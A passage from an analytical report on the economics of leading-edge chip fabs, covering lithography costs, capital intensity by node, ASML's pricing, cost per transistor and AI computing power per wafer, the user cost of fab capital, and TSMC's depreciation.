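| Two deep ultraviolet exposures | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Three deep ultraviolet exposures | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Four deep ultraviolet exposures | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| One EUV exposure | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

At these assumed costs, EUV is more expensive than multiple patterning on a layer that needs only two exposures, but it saves money on layers that need three or four. It also shortens production and leaves fewer chances to misalign one pattern with another. As nodes shrink further, some layers become too fine for a single EUV exposure, and chipmakers have to return to multiple patterning, this time with much more expensive machines.

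High-NA EUV is meant to avoid this. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and a wider cone prints finer detail. Raising it from 0.33 to 0.55 shrinks the smallest printable feature by 40%. At €350 million, a High-NA machine costs about 1.5 times as much as the average ordinary EUV machine of 2025. If one High-NA exposure replaces two ordinary ones, the machine breaks even on lithography capital at about 165 wafers an hour, three-quarters of the NXE:3800E's speed. Savings on other tools lower the break-even speed.

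The optics make that speed harder to reach, and van Gerven explains that ASML had to build much stronger wafer stages to compensate. A High-NA machine also prints only half the area in one exposure, so a fab has to print the largest AI processors in two parts. 杨 reports in *报道：ASML计划上调光刻机价格，台积电表示反对* that TSMC has called the machine too expensive for volume production and uses it only for research, while Intel has begun making chips with it. Both decisions could be sensible, because the saving depends on the chip design and how many double exposures a process has.

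Changes to the transistor mostly affect other machines. In the older FinFET design, the gate that switches the transistor covers three sides of an upright silicon fin, while in a gate-all-around transistor it surrounds several thin horizontal sheets. The space between the sheets is around 10 nanometres, according to Applied Materials, an American maker of deposition and etching tools. The fab has to fill that space with metal without leaving gaps, which is difficult with conventional deposition. Atomic layer deposition can do it, but it builds up the film about one layer of atoms at a time, so it is slow and a fab needs more of the machines.

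A gate-all-around chip takes more than 2,000 steps, 500 of them for the transistor, according to Applied Materials' *SEMICON West 2025 Technology Breakfast* (2025). The company told investors in 2024 that the move to gate-all-around would increase its available market for transistor steps from about $6 billion to $7 billion for every 100,000 wafer starts a month. The illustrative fab has half that capacity, so its tools would cost about $0.5 billion more.

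Backside power delivery moves a chip's power wires to the back of the wafer. The fab has to bond the wafer to a carrier, thin it from behind, and add wiring on the exposed side. In AllMind's *AMAT Q2 2024 Earnings Call*, the source for the transistor figures, Applied expects this to add $1 billion to the $6 billion for wiring steps, or again $0.5 billion for the illustrative fab. Savings on the front of the wafer may offset part of this cost. With the power wires gone, the signal wires have more room, so a fab can print some front layers less densely, with fewer exposures.

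More expensive machines can also replace cheaper ones outside lithography. Applied Materials' integrated systems carry out several consecutive steps under one vacuum, which protects delicate films from contamination. These systems account for around 30% of the company's systems revenue, according to its *Logic Master Class*. Any comparison of their price with that of single-purpose tools has to count all the tools they replace.

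A new process can also raise costs by making existing tools obsolete. Creative Strategies reports that chipmakers reused 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but that reuse is collapsing at the newest nodes. If a converted fab needs $18 billion of tools and the company can reuse 65% of them, it has to buy $6.3 billion of new ones. At 30% reuse, an assumed figure, it has to buy $12.6 billion. Falling reuse makes conversions more expensive but doesn't change the cost of a fab built on empty land, which needs a full set of new tools anyway.

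### Estimates of capital intensity by node

The most widely quoted estimates come from *AI Chips*, a 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The table shows their figures beside later ones, all converted to capital cost per wafer of annual capacity.

| Node | CSET, 2020 | Creative Strategies, 2026 | IBS | Crack the Market |
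|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $11,220 | – | – | – |
| 10 nm | $13,169 | – | – | – |
| 7 nm | $14,267 | – | – | – |
| 5 nm | $16,746 | $26,700 | – | $13,300 |
| 3 nm | – | – | $33,300 | – |
| 2 nm | – | $46,700–50,000 | $46,700 | $29,200 |

Khan and Mann fitted an exponential trend to the investment and capacity of 23 TSMC fab locations, then gave each node the trend value for the time it entered production. From node to node, their figures grow by almost exactly 8.3% per calendar year. The table is therefore good evidence of a trend in TSMC's costs, but it does not show whether the move to 5 nm cost more than the move to 7 nm.

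*Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (Jones, 2020) also criticised the inputs. TSMC's announced costs and capacities are often aspirations, the company equips a cleanroom over several years, and it may be expanding several nodes in the same year. Jones's firm, IC Knowledge, instead lists the steps in each process, looks up the speed and price of the tools, and calculates what each fab must have bought. Its total for all TSMC's fabs closely matched the company's reported capital spending.

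Bottom-up modelling is better for comparing nodes because it can trace a rise in cost to particular steps. Jones found that CSET's capital figures were close at 90 nm but further off at each smaller node. However, the detailed node costs are a commercial product. TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) applies the same model to TSMC's 5, 3 and 2 nm nodes and again compares it with the company's disclosures.

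The figures in the other columns are less well supported. IBS's 2 nm estimate is a forecast. The *Semiconductor Equipment Primer* from Crack the Market, an investor newsletter, gives $160 million for each 1,000 wafers a month of capacity at 5 nm and $350 million at 2 nm, but doesn't explain its method. At the 2 nm rate, a fab the size of the illustrative one would cost $17.5 billion, so the figure may cover only equipment.

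The 5 nm estimates differ by a factor of two, but the sources agree more closely on growth. Creative Strategies estimates that capital intensity rises by 75% to 88% between 5 nm in 2020 and 2 nm in 2025, or 12% to 13% a year. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter over those years, so real growth is roughly 7% to 9% a year if the 5 nm figure is in 2020 dollars. Khan and Mann's growth rate of 8.3% is also in constant dollars, so inflation may explain much of the apparent acceleration since 2020. The newsletter's figures imply faster growth of 17% a year before adjusting for inflation.

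IBS estimates that a fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs $8 billion, or 40%, more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and the process changes explain only part of that increase. According to MarketBeat's *Applied Materials Q1 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, gate-all-around transistors and backside power together increase Applied's available market by more than 15%, to around $14 billion for 100,000 wafers a month. That increase is about $1 billion for a fab of the size IBS describes. Ten extra EUV passes per wafer would require four more of the newest machines, adding another $1.1 billion.

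That leaves almost $6 billion unexplained. Some of it could come from inspection, cleaning and deep ultraviolet tools, more expensive buildings or general inflation. IBS may also have overestimated the increase. Until someone publishes a full list of tools for both nodes, it is better to treat 40% as an upper estimate for one change of node than as a rate to extrapolate.

Equipment makers' statements need careful reading. *How to Think About Rising WFE Intensity* (Bajikar, 2022) attributes rising equipment spending to greater capacity as well as greater complexity, so a supplier's sales can grow through added capacity alone while capital per wafer stays flat. SemiAnalysis checked claims by KLA, which makes inspection tools, and found that they implied an implausibly low cost for a 5 nm wafer. KLA also contradicted itself later in the same presentation by describing capital intensity as increasing.

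### Better machines, higher costs or market power

A tool's price may rise because the tool does more or costs more to make, or because the supplier can charge more. ASML is the best case for testing the last explanation because it has no competitor in EUV lithography.

Most of the recent rise in ASML's prices came with better machines. The NXE:3800E is 37.5% faster than its predecessor, while the average price of ordinary EUV machines rose 28% in 2025. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because some machines sold in 2024 were already the newer model. On ASML's 2025 results call, management described the price increase as "commensurate" with the increase in speed, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*.

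Over a longer period, the price per unit of throughput has risen. An EUV machine cost about $120 million in 2020. If that was the NXE:3400C, its buyer paid about $0.9 million for each wafer per hour of throughput, compared with $1.2 million at the 2025 average price. The 35% increase is somewhat more than general inflation. The newer machine also aligns each layer more precisely, a benefit that throughput does not measure.

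Pricing by speed is consistent with ASML having market power. In a competitive market, suppliers that learned to make faster machines cheaply would have to pass much of the benefit to customers, lowering the price per pass. ASML's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from 51.3% in 2024 to 52.8% in 2025. The company attributes part of the rise to a favourable mix of EUV models, which suggests that the new machine's price rose by more than its production cost.

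High-NA machines, by contrast, lowered the margin. Their very high price therefore seems to reflect high production costs, at least while ASML makes only a few a year. ASML's orders also include inflation-related adjustments, which pass ordinary cost increases on to customers (ASML, 2026).

The margin has since widened further, reaching 57.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026). That is already within the 56% to 60% range ASML was aiming for by 2030. The ratio of price to production cost rose by 11% compared with 2025. Market power is only one possible reason for the increase. Upgrades and services can earn more than new machines. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) also reports that ASML is raising output by about 30% a year without new cleanrooms, so it can spread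 fixed costs over more machines.

The price of an unchanged machine would be a better test, and ASML may soon provide one. It reportedly plans to raise prices across its equipment, and TSMC objects. Such increases are rare for ASML and could fall hardest on Chinese chipmakers, which have the fewest alternatives (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*). If ASML charges more for the same machine when customers have fewer alternatives, quality and production costs can't explain the difference.

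The evidence may stay mixed because ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, justifies possible price increases by citing productivity gains. Shilov (2026), in *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools*, reports that the company wants prices to reflect all of a machine's advantages, not only its speed. Separating the causes would require data on each model's contract prices, production costs, speed, precision and running time. Dassen also said long delivery times would delay the effect of any increase, so the price rises discussed in July probably explain little of the third-quarter margin.

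By a rough calculation, supplier profit above a normal return probably accounts for less than a fifth of the illustrative fab's cost. ASML's operating income, after research costs, was 34.6% of sales in 2025. If a normal return required only 10%, an assumed figure, ASML could charge 27% less. The 11 machines in the example would then cost about $660 million less, saving under 3% of the fab's cost. If every toolmaker had ASML's margin and cut prices by the same proportion, the saving would be about $4.9 billion, or a fifth of the fab's cost. The actual saving would probably be smaller, since most other toolmakers face competitors.

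Tariffs can raise the price of a tool without improving it or adding to its maker's profit. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* estimated that the American tariffs of 2025 would raise the cost of importing a High-NA module from $500 million to $604 million. A company building a fab in the United States would bear the extra $104 million, but for the country it is mostly a payment to the government, so it belongs in the price of capacity but not in its resource cost.

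## What a costlier wafer yields in transistors and computing power

A wafer that needs more capital can still make transistors cheaper, as long as it carries enough more of them. The result depends on one ratio:

capital per transistor, new node ÷ old node = growth in capital per wafer ÷ growth in working transistors per wafer

Both terms on the right are growth factors, so a 40% rise counts as 1.4. If the answer is below 1, capital per transistor has fallen. Three things determine the number of working transistors:

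working transistors per wafer = density × total area of the chips × yield

Density is the number of transistors per square millimetre. The total area of the chips is a little less than that of the wafer, because rectangular chips don't fit neatly round the edge. Larger chips leave more of the wafer unused.

Suppose capital per wafer rises by 40% from one node to the next and density rises by 60%, while chip area and yield stay the same. Dividing 1.4 by 1.6 gives 0.875, so capital per transistor falls by 12.5%. A lower yield can undo this. If 80% of chips worked on the old node and only 70% work on the new one, the number of working transistors per wafer rises by 40% instead of 60%, which only matches the rise in capital. Yields usually start low on a new node and improve with experience, so its capital per working transistor may start above the old node's and fall below it by the third year.

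Defects reduce yield most on large chips. In the simplest model, yield equals e to the power of minus the expected number of defects per chip. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, yield is 90% for a chip of 1 square centimetre but 45% for one of 8 square centimetres, which is close to the largest that an ordinary scanner can print in one exposure. Designers of AI processors include spare circuits to limit this loss. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI processors, builds 144 cores into its H100 chip but sells it with 132 switched on, so a chip with a defective core can still be used.

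### Memory cells and analogue circuits

A 60% gain in density usually applies only to logic, the circuits that do the calculating. A processor also contains memory cells that hold data close to the logic, and analogue circuits that handle power and communicate with other chips. Memory cells are harder to shrink because their transistors are already tightly packed, and the cells become unreliable if the transistors vary too much. Analogue circuits must be a certain size to handle their voltages and currents.

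Take a chip whose area is 50% logic, 30% memory cells and 20% analogue. At the new node, logic density rises by 60%, memory density by 5% and analogue density not at all. The same design now takes up this share of its old area:

0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.3 ÷ 1.05 + 0.2 = 0.798

Overall density therefore rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.798, or about 25%. The area-weighted average of the three gains, 31.5%, overstates the increase because logic takes up a smaller share of the chip once it has shrunk. If capital per wafer again rises by 40%, capital per transistor rises by about 12%. Logic density would have to more than double to keep capital per transistor from rising for this chip.

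The 5% gain for memory is realistic for recent nodes, where gains are much smaller than they used to be. Or-Bach, who runs the chip-stacking company MonolithIC 3D, writes that memory cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm, which slightly overstates the slowdown because TSMC has since reported denser memory at 2 nm.

Suppose designers respond by splitting the chip, moving only the logic to the new node and keeping the memory and analogue circuits on a separate chip at the old one. The logic needs 0.3125 of the original area at 1.4 times the capital per unit of area, and the rest needs 0.5 of the area at the old cost. The total is 0.94, so capital for the same design falls by 6% instead of rising by 12%, before the cost of joining the two chips. The chip designer AMD already stacks extra memory on some of its processors in this way.

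### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nm?

TSMC began mass production at 28 nm around 2012, and the industry has argued since then about whether later nodes made transistors any cheaper. The answer depends partly on the chip, since the same node can lower the cost per transistor in a chip that is mostly logic and raise it in one that is mostly memory. The two sides also measure different things.

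The earlier fall in transistor costs is undisputed. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Flamm (2018) treats the cost of a transistor as the processing cost per unit area of good silicon multiplied by the area the transistor occupies. Until the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years and halved that area. Processing cost per unit area hardly rose over long periods, because larger wafers offset the more expensive processes. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by about 21% a year, and by almost 30% a year once nodes began arriving every two years.

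Google's Milind Shah made the best-known case that the decline ended. At an engineering conference in 2023, he showed a slide that said transistor cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Under the old trend, each generation would have cut the cost by about 30%. Shah measured the cost of 100 million gates, the small groups of transistors that carry out logical operations. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that this cost had risen since 2012, while PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* describes the 5 nm and 3 nm figures as only slightly higher. Or-Bach says the slide confirms a prediction he made in 2014, though his company stands to gain if ordinary scaling has ended.

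Several manufacturers and their customers had complained earlier about the cost per transistor. Flamm quotes Samsung's director of foundry marketing as saying that it rose at 14 nm and would keep rising. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation and kept their graphics processors on 28 nm for five years.

Many charts from that period are not independent evidence. According to the design-software company Cadence, Greg Yeric of the chip designer ARM told a conference that all the graphs of rising transistor costs came from a single model-based report by IBS. One chart that Flamm reproduces is credited to "Jones (2015)", probably Handel Jones of IBS and not Scotten Jones of IC Knowledge. Scotten Jones's step-by-step cost model suits the question better, but it needs a figure for transistor density, and the result will look better for pure logic than for a whole chip.

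Intel was the main company arguing that costs were still falling. It showed investors its manufacturing cost per transistor in 2012 and again in 2015, and Flamm read the values off both charts:

| Intel node (year) | Cost index, 2012 version | Cost index, 2015 version |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm (2004) | 100 | 100 |
| 45 nm (2007) | 27.5 | 50.3 |
| 22 nm (2012) | 11.2 | 26.0 |
| 14 nm (2014) | – | 16.1 |

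Transistor costs fall at every node in both versions, but the cost at 22 nm relative to 90 nm is more than twice as high in the 2015 version as in the 2012 version. Flamm thinks Intel had probably switched from the density of its actual chips to a theoretical density that ignores the extra space needed for wiring.

This weakens Intel's evidence but does not overturn it. In the 2015 version, processing cost per unit of area rose 29% between 22 nm and 14 nm while density roughly doubled, so cost per transistor fell 38%. If density on real chips had risen only 60%, cost per transistor would still have fallen 19%.

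Intel's size may also explain why its costs fell while its competitors' customers saw no savings. Designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at 90 nm and $270 million at 16/14 nm, according to estimates that Flamm cites. A design cost of $270 million adds $2.70 to each chip if a company sells 100 million, but $270 if it sells one million. Some charts of cost per transistor include design and others cover only the foundry's processing, so costs can rise on one chart and fall on another for the same node.

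### Cost and price

A company such as Google or Nvidia mainly sees the price of a wafer, which can diverge from the cost of making it for years. Flamm finds that Intel's quality-adjusted list prices for desktop processors fell by less than 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. Intel's manufacturing cost per transistor fell by at least 13% a year at the time, on either version of its figures.

Nvidia's large processors allow a check on later nodes, because three of them are almost the same size. According to the company's specifications, the V100 has 21.1 billion transistors at 12 nm, the A100 has 54.2 billion at 7 nm and the H100 has 80 billion on a version of TSMC's 5 nm process. Each occupies between 814 and 826 square millimetres. Besides capital per yearly wafer, CSET's 2020 paper estimates wafer prices, at $3,984 for 16/12 nm, $9,346 for 7 nm and $16,988 for 5 nm. With equal yields,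 these numbers imply the following changes:

| Change per transistor | 12 nm to 7 nm | 7 nm to 5 nm | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, CSET | −50% | −20% | −61% |
| Capital, with Creative Strategies' estimate for 5 nm | −50% | +27% | −37% |
| Wafer price, CSET | −9% | +23% | +12% |

The price per transistor hardly changed over the whole period, which roughly matches Shah's slide, while the capital per transistor fell by more than a third even on the higher estimate, so both sides of the dispute can be right. The price row probably exaggerates the increase, because CSET modelled all its prices for 2020, when the equipment for 5 nm was new and much of the equipment for 16/12 nm was already written off. From 7 nm to 5 nm, capital per transistor falls in one row and rises in the other, so that fall is much less certain than the one before it.

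Creative Strategies argues that cost per transistor was nearly flat up to N3E, a version of TSMC's 3 nm process, and now rises at the newest nodes, N2 and A16. TSMC advertises a density gain of about 15% from N3E to N2 for a chip with the same mix of circuits as the example above. If capital per wafer rises by 40%, as IBS estimates, capital per transistor rises by 22%. If we count only the identifiable process changes, capital per wafer rises by roughly 10% and capital per transistor falls by 4%. The claim that cost per transistor now rises with each node therefore depends on the unexplained part of IBS's estimate.

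### From transistors to calculations

Smaller transistors used to be faster as well as cheaper. A transistor that was 30% shorter could switch about 40% more often and used half the power. This stopped working around 2004, because chips running at higher clock speeds produced more heat than ordinary cooling could remove. Flamm shows the effect on Intel's desktop processors, whose performance on standard tests grew by about 60% a year in the late 1990s but by only 17% to 25% a year from 2005 to 2016.

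Chip designers began putting more cores on each chip. Extra cores help only if software can divide the work between them, and much ordinary software can't. AI models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of small circuits can do at once, so AI processors can use almost any number of extra transistors.

The next table converts Nvidia's specifications into computing power per wafer. It assumes that every wafer holds 60 large chips and 80% of them work. The B200 joins two large chips in one processor, so a wafer yields half as many B200s as single-chip processors. The figures are for 16-bit numbers and exclude the shortcut of skipping zeros, which doubles the speeds Nvidia advertises. A petaflop/s is a thousand trillion calculations a second.

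| Processor | Node | Power, watts | Petaflop/s per processor | Petaflop/s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 300 | 0.125 | 6.0 |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 400 | 0.312 | 15.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 5 nm class | 700 | 0.989 | 47.5 |
| B200 (2024) | 5 nm class | 1,000 | 2.25 | 54.0 |

From the V100 to the A100, computing power per wafer rose 2.5-fold, almost exactly as much as the number of transistors. From the A100 to the H100 it rose 3.2-fold, though the number of transistors rose by less than half. The H100 has 22% more working cores, each core does twice as many calculations per clock cycle, and the clock runs 30% faster, which together multiply to 3.2. Part of the gain came from a 75% increase in power consumption.

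The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, but it uses twice as much silicon on a similar process, so a wafer of B200s has only 14% more computing power than a wafer of H100s. However, each of the B200's two chips uses about 500 watts, compared with 700 for an H100, so the B200 does 59% more calculations per watt. For a data centre that can't get more electricity, this efficiency may matter more than saving silicon.

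Capital per unit of computing power fell much faster than capital per transistor over this period. By CSET's figures, the capacity to make one petaflop/s of processors a year required about $1,870 of fab capital with the V100, $950 with the A100 and $350 with the H100. With Creative Strategies' higher estimate for 5 nm, the H100 figure is $560, still 70% lower than the V100's. These amounts cover the fab for the main chips but exclude packaging and memory.

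Lower precision also increases computing power per wafer. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is smaller than one for 16-bit numbers and has half as much data to move, and Nvidia's recent chips do about twice as many calculations each time the number of bits halves. An H100 wafer provides 95 petaflop/s at 8 bits, and a B200 wafer provides 216 at 4 bits. The B200 figure is 2.3 times as high, but at equal precision a B200 wafer provides only 14% more computing power.

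Over a longer period the distortion is larger. Going from the A100 at 16 bits to the B200 at 4 bits multiplies computing power per wafer by 14.4, a factor of 3.6 at constant precision times a factor of 4 from using fewer bits. The second factor can be a real saving if the AI model still works well with less precise numbers, but it can't continue for long because two more halvings would reduce each number to a single bit.

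The DIGITIMES analyst Tony Huang estimates that moving from 28 nm to A16 raises computing density about 80-fold for a given chip area, or 320-fold with advanced packaging, according to I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* (2025). The 80-fold figure is the right one for calculating capital per unit of computing power, because much of the additional factor of four presumably comes from stacking or joining more silicon in one package, which requires more wafers. Capital per wafer rises about sixfold over the same range, if CSET's $8,144 for 28 nm is compared with Creative Strategies' $50,000 for the newest nodes. Capital per unit of computing power would then fall by more than 90%.

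### More wafers or better chips

The world's AI computing power can grow because fabs process more wafers for AI or because each wafer provides more computing power. A model of fab investment needs an estimate of how much each contributes.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023 (Juniewicz and You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Epoch infers the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and the price of each chip (Epoch AI, *Methodology*), so an error in a price produces an error in the number of chips. It then converts the chips to H100 equivalents using each chip's peak speed at 8 bits (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). Because the precision is fixed, the move to 4-bit numbers does not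 inflate the growth rate.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia supplies over 60% of this computing power. Since 2024, Nvidia's main product has changed from the H100 generation to the B200 generation, which provides about 14% more computing power per wafer at both 8-bit and 16-bit precision, or about 7% a year over two years. If other designers' chips had improved equally slowly, the number of wafers used for AI would have grown 2.3-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.07). More wafers would then account for over 90% of the growth in computing power, measured in logarithms, the usual way to divide growth between factors that are multiplied together.

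Google's TPU processors have improved faster. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, while the total computing power shipped doubled. The average TPU therefore became 21% more powerful in three months as newer models replaced older ones. The increase in the number of chips accounts for about 72% of the growth in computing power, and the increase in wafers accounts for a larger share if the newer TPUs contain more silicon.

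Data from a single quarter during a product change are weak evidence of the annual rate. Assuming that computing power per wafer rose by 30% a year across all designers, the number of wafers would have grown 1.9-fold a year and accounted for about 70% of the growth in computing power. More wafers therefore probably contributed between 70% and 90% of the growth since 2024. That share could fall soon. Nvidia has begun to ship Rubin, its next generation of chips, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July, according to Epoch AI, so the estimate does not yet include any gain from them.

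Counting processors instead of wafers gives a different split. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), also from Epoch, finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, as the number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. By this measure, better chips provided half of the growth. But a processor made of two large chips appears in such data as one better chip, even though the fab has to make twice as much silicon for it.

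The extra wafers did not all require new fabs. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025, although they used over 90% of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. They could expand by taking wafers that would otherwise have gone into phones and laptops. If their wafer use grew 2.3-fold a year, it would equal all of 2025's output in about two and a half years. At 1.9-fold growth, it would take a little over three. Foundries are adding capacity, which postpones that point, but AI can't keep growing at this pace for long without a large expansion of leading-edge fabs.

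Epoch's second estimate shows much faster growth because it measures a different kind of capacity. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how much work the world's AI chips could do running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling an AI model repeatedly. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both figures describe the total stock of chips, whereas the 2.5-fold figure describes new sales. The 2.6-fold and 2.5-fold figures are similar because when sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at that rate too.

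Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.77, so each unit of raw computing power could do 77% more of this work than a year earlier. Agents produce text one piece at a time, and the processor must fetch large amounts of data from memory for each piece, so it often waits for data. Li's index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), therefore counts memory and the links between chips as well as calculations. Newer processors have much faster memory and links relative to their calculating speed.

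Anyone running agents benefits from the 77% gain, but most of it didn't come from the logic wafer, and fab capital didn't fund that part. The gain also shrinks as memory catches up and calculating speed becomes the limit again. A model that measures output in agent work can use the 4.6-fold growth, but it has to include the cost of the memory and links. Comparing that growth with fab capital alone would make leading-edge wafers look far more productive than they are.

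## How much fab capital adds to the cost of an AI chip

A fab makes chips for many years, so only part of its price belongs to the chips of any one year. The user cost of capital measures that part:

yearly user cost = purchase price × (required return + economic depreciation − gain in the asset's price)

The required return is what investors could earn on another investment of similar risk. Economic depreciation is the share of its value that the asset loses in a year as it wears out and becomes outdated. The gain is the yearly rise in the price of an identical new asset, which offsets part of that loss.

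Suppose investors in the illustrative fab require a 10% annual return. The fab costs $24 billion new and would sell for $20.4 billion a year later, a loss of 15%, while the price of an identical new fab stays the same. Holding it for the year costs $2.4 billion in required return and $3.6 billion in lost value. The total of $6 billion is 25% of the purchase price, or $10,000 for each of the 600,000 wafers the fab can process.

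The 10% required return is close to the 9.5% a year at which TSMC discounted future cash flows when it checked at the end of 2025 whether its goodwill had lost value. TSMC borrows at far lower rates, 1.3% to 3.3% on the debt that finances new plant, but lenders get their money back first, and shareholders bear most of the risk that demand for chips collapses. Using 2% as the required return would ignore that risk and cut the user cost from 25% to 17%.

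### Why a more expensive successor brings no capital gain

The last term in the formula, the gain, is easy to get wrong when each new fab costs more than the one before. IBS estimates that the cost of a new fab rose by about 12% a year between 3 nm and 2 nm. Entering that 12% as the gain would wrongly cut the user cost from 25% to 13%.

The owner of a 3 nm fab can't sell it for the price of a 2 nm fab, because it can't make 2 nm wafers without new tools. The relevant price is the cost of building another 3 nm fab. If toolmakers charge more for the same machines, that cost rises and the owner gains. But the 3 nm fab is worth no more than before if a 2 nm fab costs more because its wafers need more steps. The older fab may even lose value faster as customers move to the newer node, and that loss belongs in economic depreciation.

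General inflation can cause a similar error. A nominal required return of 9.5% already includes compensation for inflation, so the gain has to include inflation too. If the return is adjusted for inflation, the gain should include only price rises beyond general inflation.

### Accounting depreciation and economic life

Accounting depreciation follows a fixed schedule. TSMC writes off machinery in equal amounts over five years, cleanrooms and electrical plant over ten, and main buildings over twenty. If the illustrative fab consists of $18 billion of tools, $4 billion of building services and a $2 billion shell, depreciation is $4.1 billion a year for the first five years and $0.5 billion a year for the next five. The charge per wafer drops from about $6,800 to about $800.

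The fab still has a significant cost in its sixth year because its owner could sell it or keep earning from it. The accounting charge also leaves out the required return, which is $4,000 per wafer in the first year.

TSMC's accounts suggest that its machinery lasts well beyond five years. In 2025 the company owned an average of about NT$6.0 trillion of machinery, measured at original cost. Depreciating all of it over five years would have produced a charge of NT$1.2 trillion for the year, but the actual charge was NT$590 billion, so about half of the machinery was already fully depreciated. TSMC disposed of or retired only NT$56 billion of machinery that year, less than 1%, even though its policy is to remove any item it expects no further benefit from. The company is also converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers in Taiwan, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co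 Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

If earnings stay level, the required return is 9.5% and the building lasts twenty years, the illustrative fab's yearly charge is 22% of its price with tools that last five years, or 15% with tools that last ten. In practice, a leading-edge fab earns most while its node is new, and a tool that still runs after ten years may earn much less than it did at first, so the charge should start higher and fall with age.

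A charge of 25% is therefore reasonable for chips from a new fab but too high as an average over the fab's life. At 15%, all the amounts of fab capital below would be 40% smaller.

### The illustrative accelerator

The owner bears the yearly charge whether the fab is full or half empty, so each wafer costs more when the fab is less busy:

capital cost per wafer = capital per yearly wafer × user cost rate ÷ utilisation

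At 80% utilisation, the illustrative fab's capital cost per wafer rises from $10,000 to $12,500. A fab with idle tools can make one more wafer without new capital. Over the long run, though, a company that expects some idle capacity in bad years has to recover the cost of that capacity from the wafers it sells.

Suppose a wafer yields 50 usable large chips, close to the 48 in the earlier examples. Fab capital then adds $250 to the cost of each chip, and $500 to the cost of an AI processor (an "accelerator") that contains two. The next table compares this $500 with the assumed costs of making the accelerator, buying it, and buying and installing it in a data centre.

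| Cost of one accelerator | Amount | Share that is fab capital | Amount if fab capital doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $6,500 | 7.7% | $7,000 |
| Sale price | $35,000 | 1.4% | $35,500 |
| Installed cost | $50,000 | 1.0% | $50,500 |

If the capital needed per wafer doubled and nothing else changed, the accelerator would cost $500, or 7.7%, more to make. A buyer would pay 1.4% more if each seller along the way raised its price by just that $500.

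### Wafer prices and foundry margins

Wafer prices cover much more than the foundry's capital costs. Epoch AI uses a median price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer (range $16,000 to $19,000) and $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer (range $17,000 to $22,000). The 3 nm price may be slightly low, because dividing Epoch's figure for TSMC's 3 nm revenue in 2025 by SemiAnalysis's estimate of the number of wafers shipped gives an average of about $21,600.

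TSMC's accounts show how much of its revenue goes to depreciation. The 2026 figures come from its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

| Share of TSMC's revenue | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 22.6% | 17.8% | 15.0% |
| Other operating costs | 31.7% | 31.3% | 25.8% |
| Operating profit | 45.7% | 50.8% | 59.3% |

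Depreciation fell by a third as a share of TSMC's revenue while new fabs were getting more expensive. The amount of depreciation hardly changed between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue grew by 36%. Depreciation stayed nearly flat partly because machinery that TSMC has fully depreciated no longer adds to the charge. The company also starts depreciating new plant only when it is ready for use, and at the end of 2025 it had NT$1.5 trillion of plant still under construction or installation. The falling share therefore does not show that new capacity needs less capital.

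Adding a 9.5% return on the average book value of TSMC's property, plant and equipment raises the capital cost for 2025 to about 26% of revenue. At that rate, capital accounts for about $4,500 of the price of a $17,000 wafer. The share should be higher for a new fab, because TSMC's average includes older machinery with a book value close to zero. By IBS's estimates, a 25% charge on a 2 nm fab comes to about $11,700 per wafer, or 39% of the expected $30,000 price.

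New nodes also lower the foundry's profit margin for a time. In July 2026 TSMC expected the start of large-scale 2 nm production to cut its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year. According to 张, in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, the margin fell from 67.7% in the second quarter to 66.4% in the third. That is still very high for a manufacturer.

### Fab capital in Nvidia's B200

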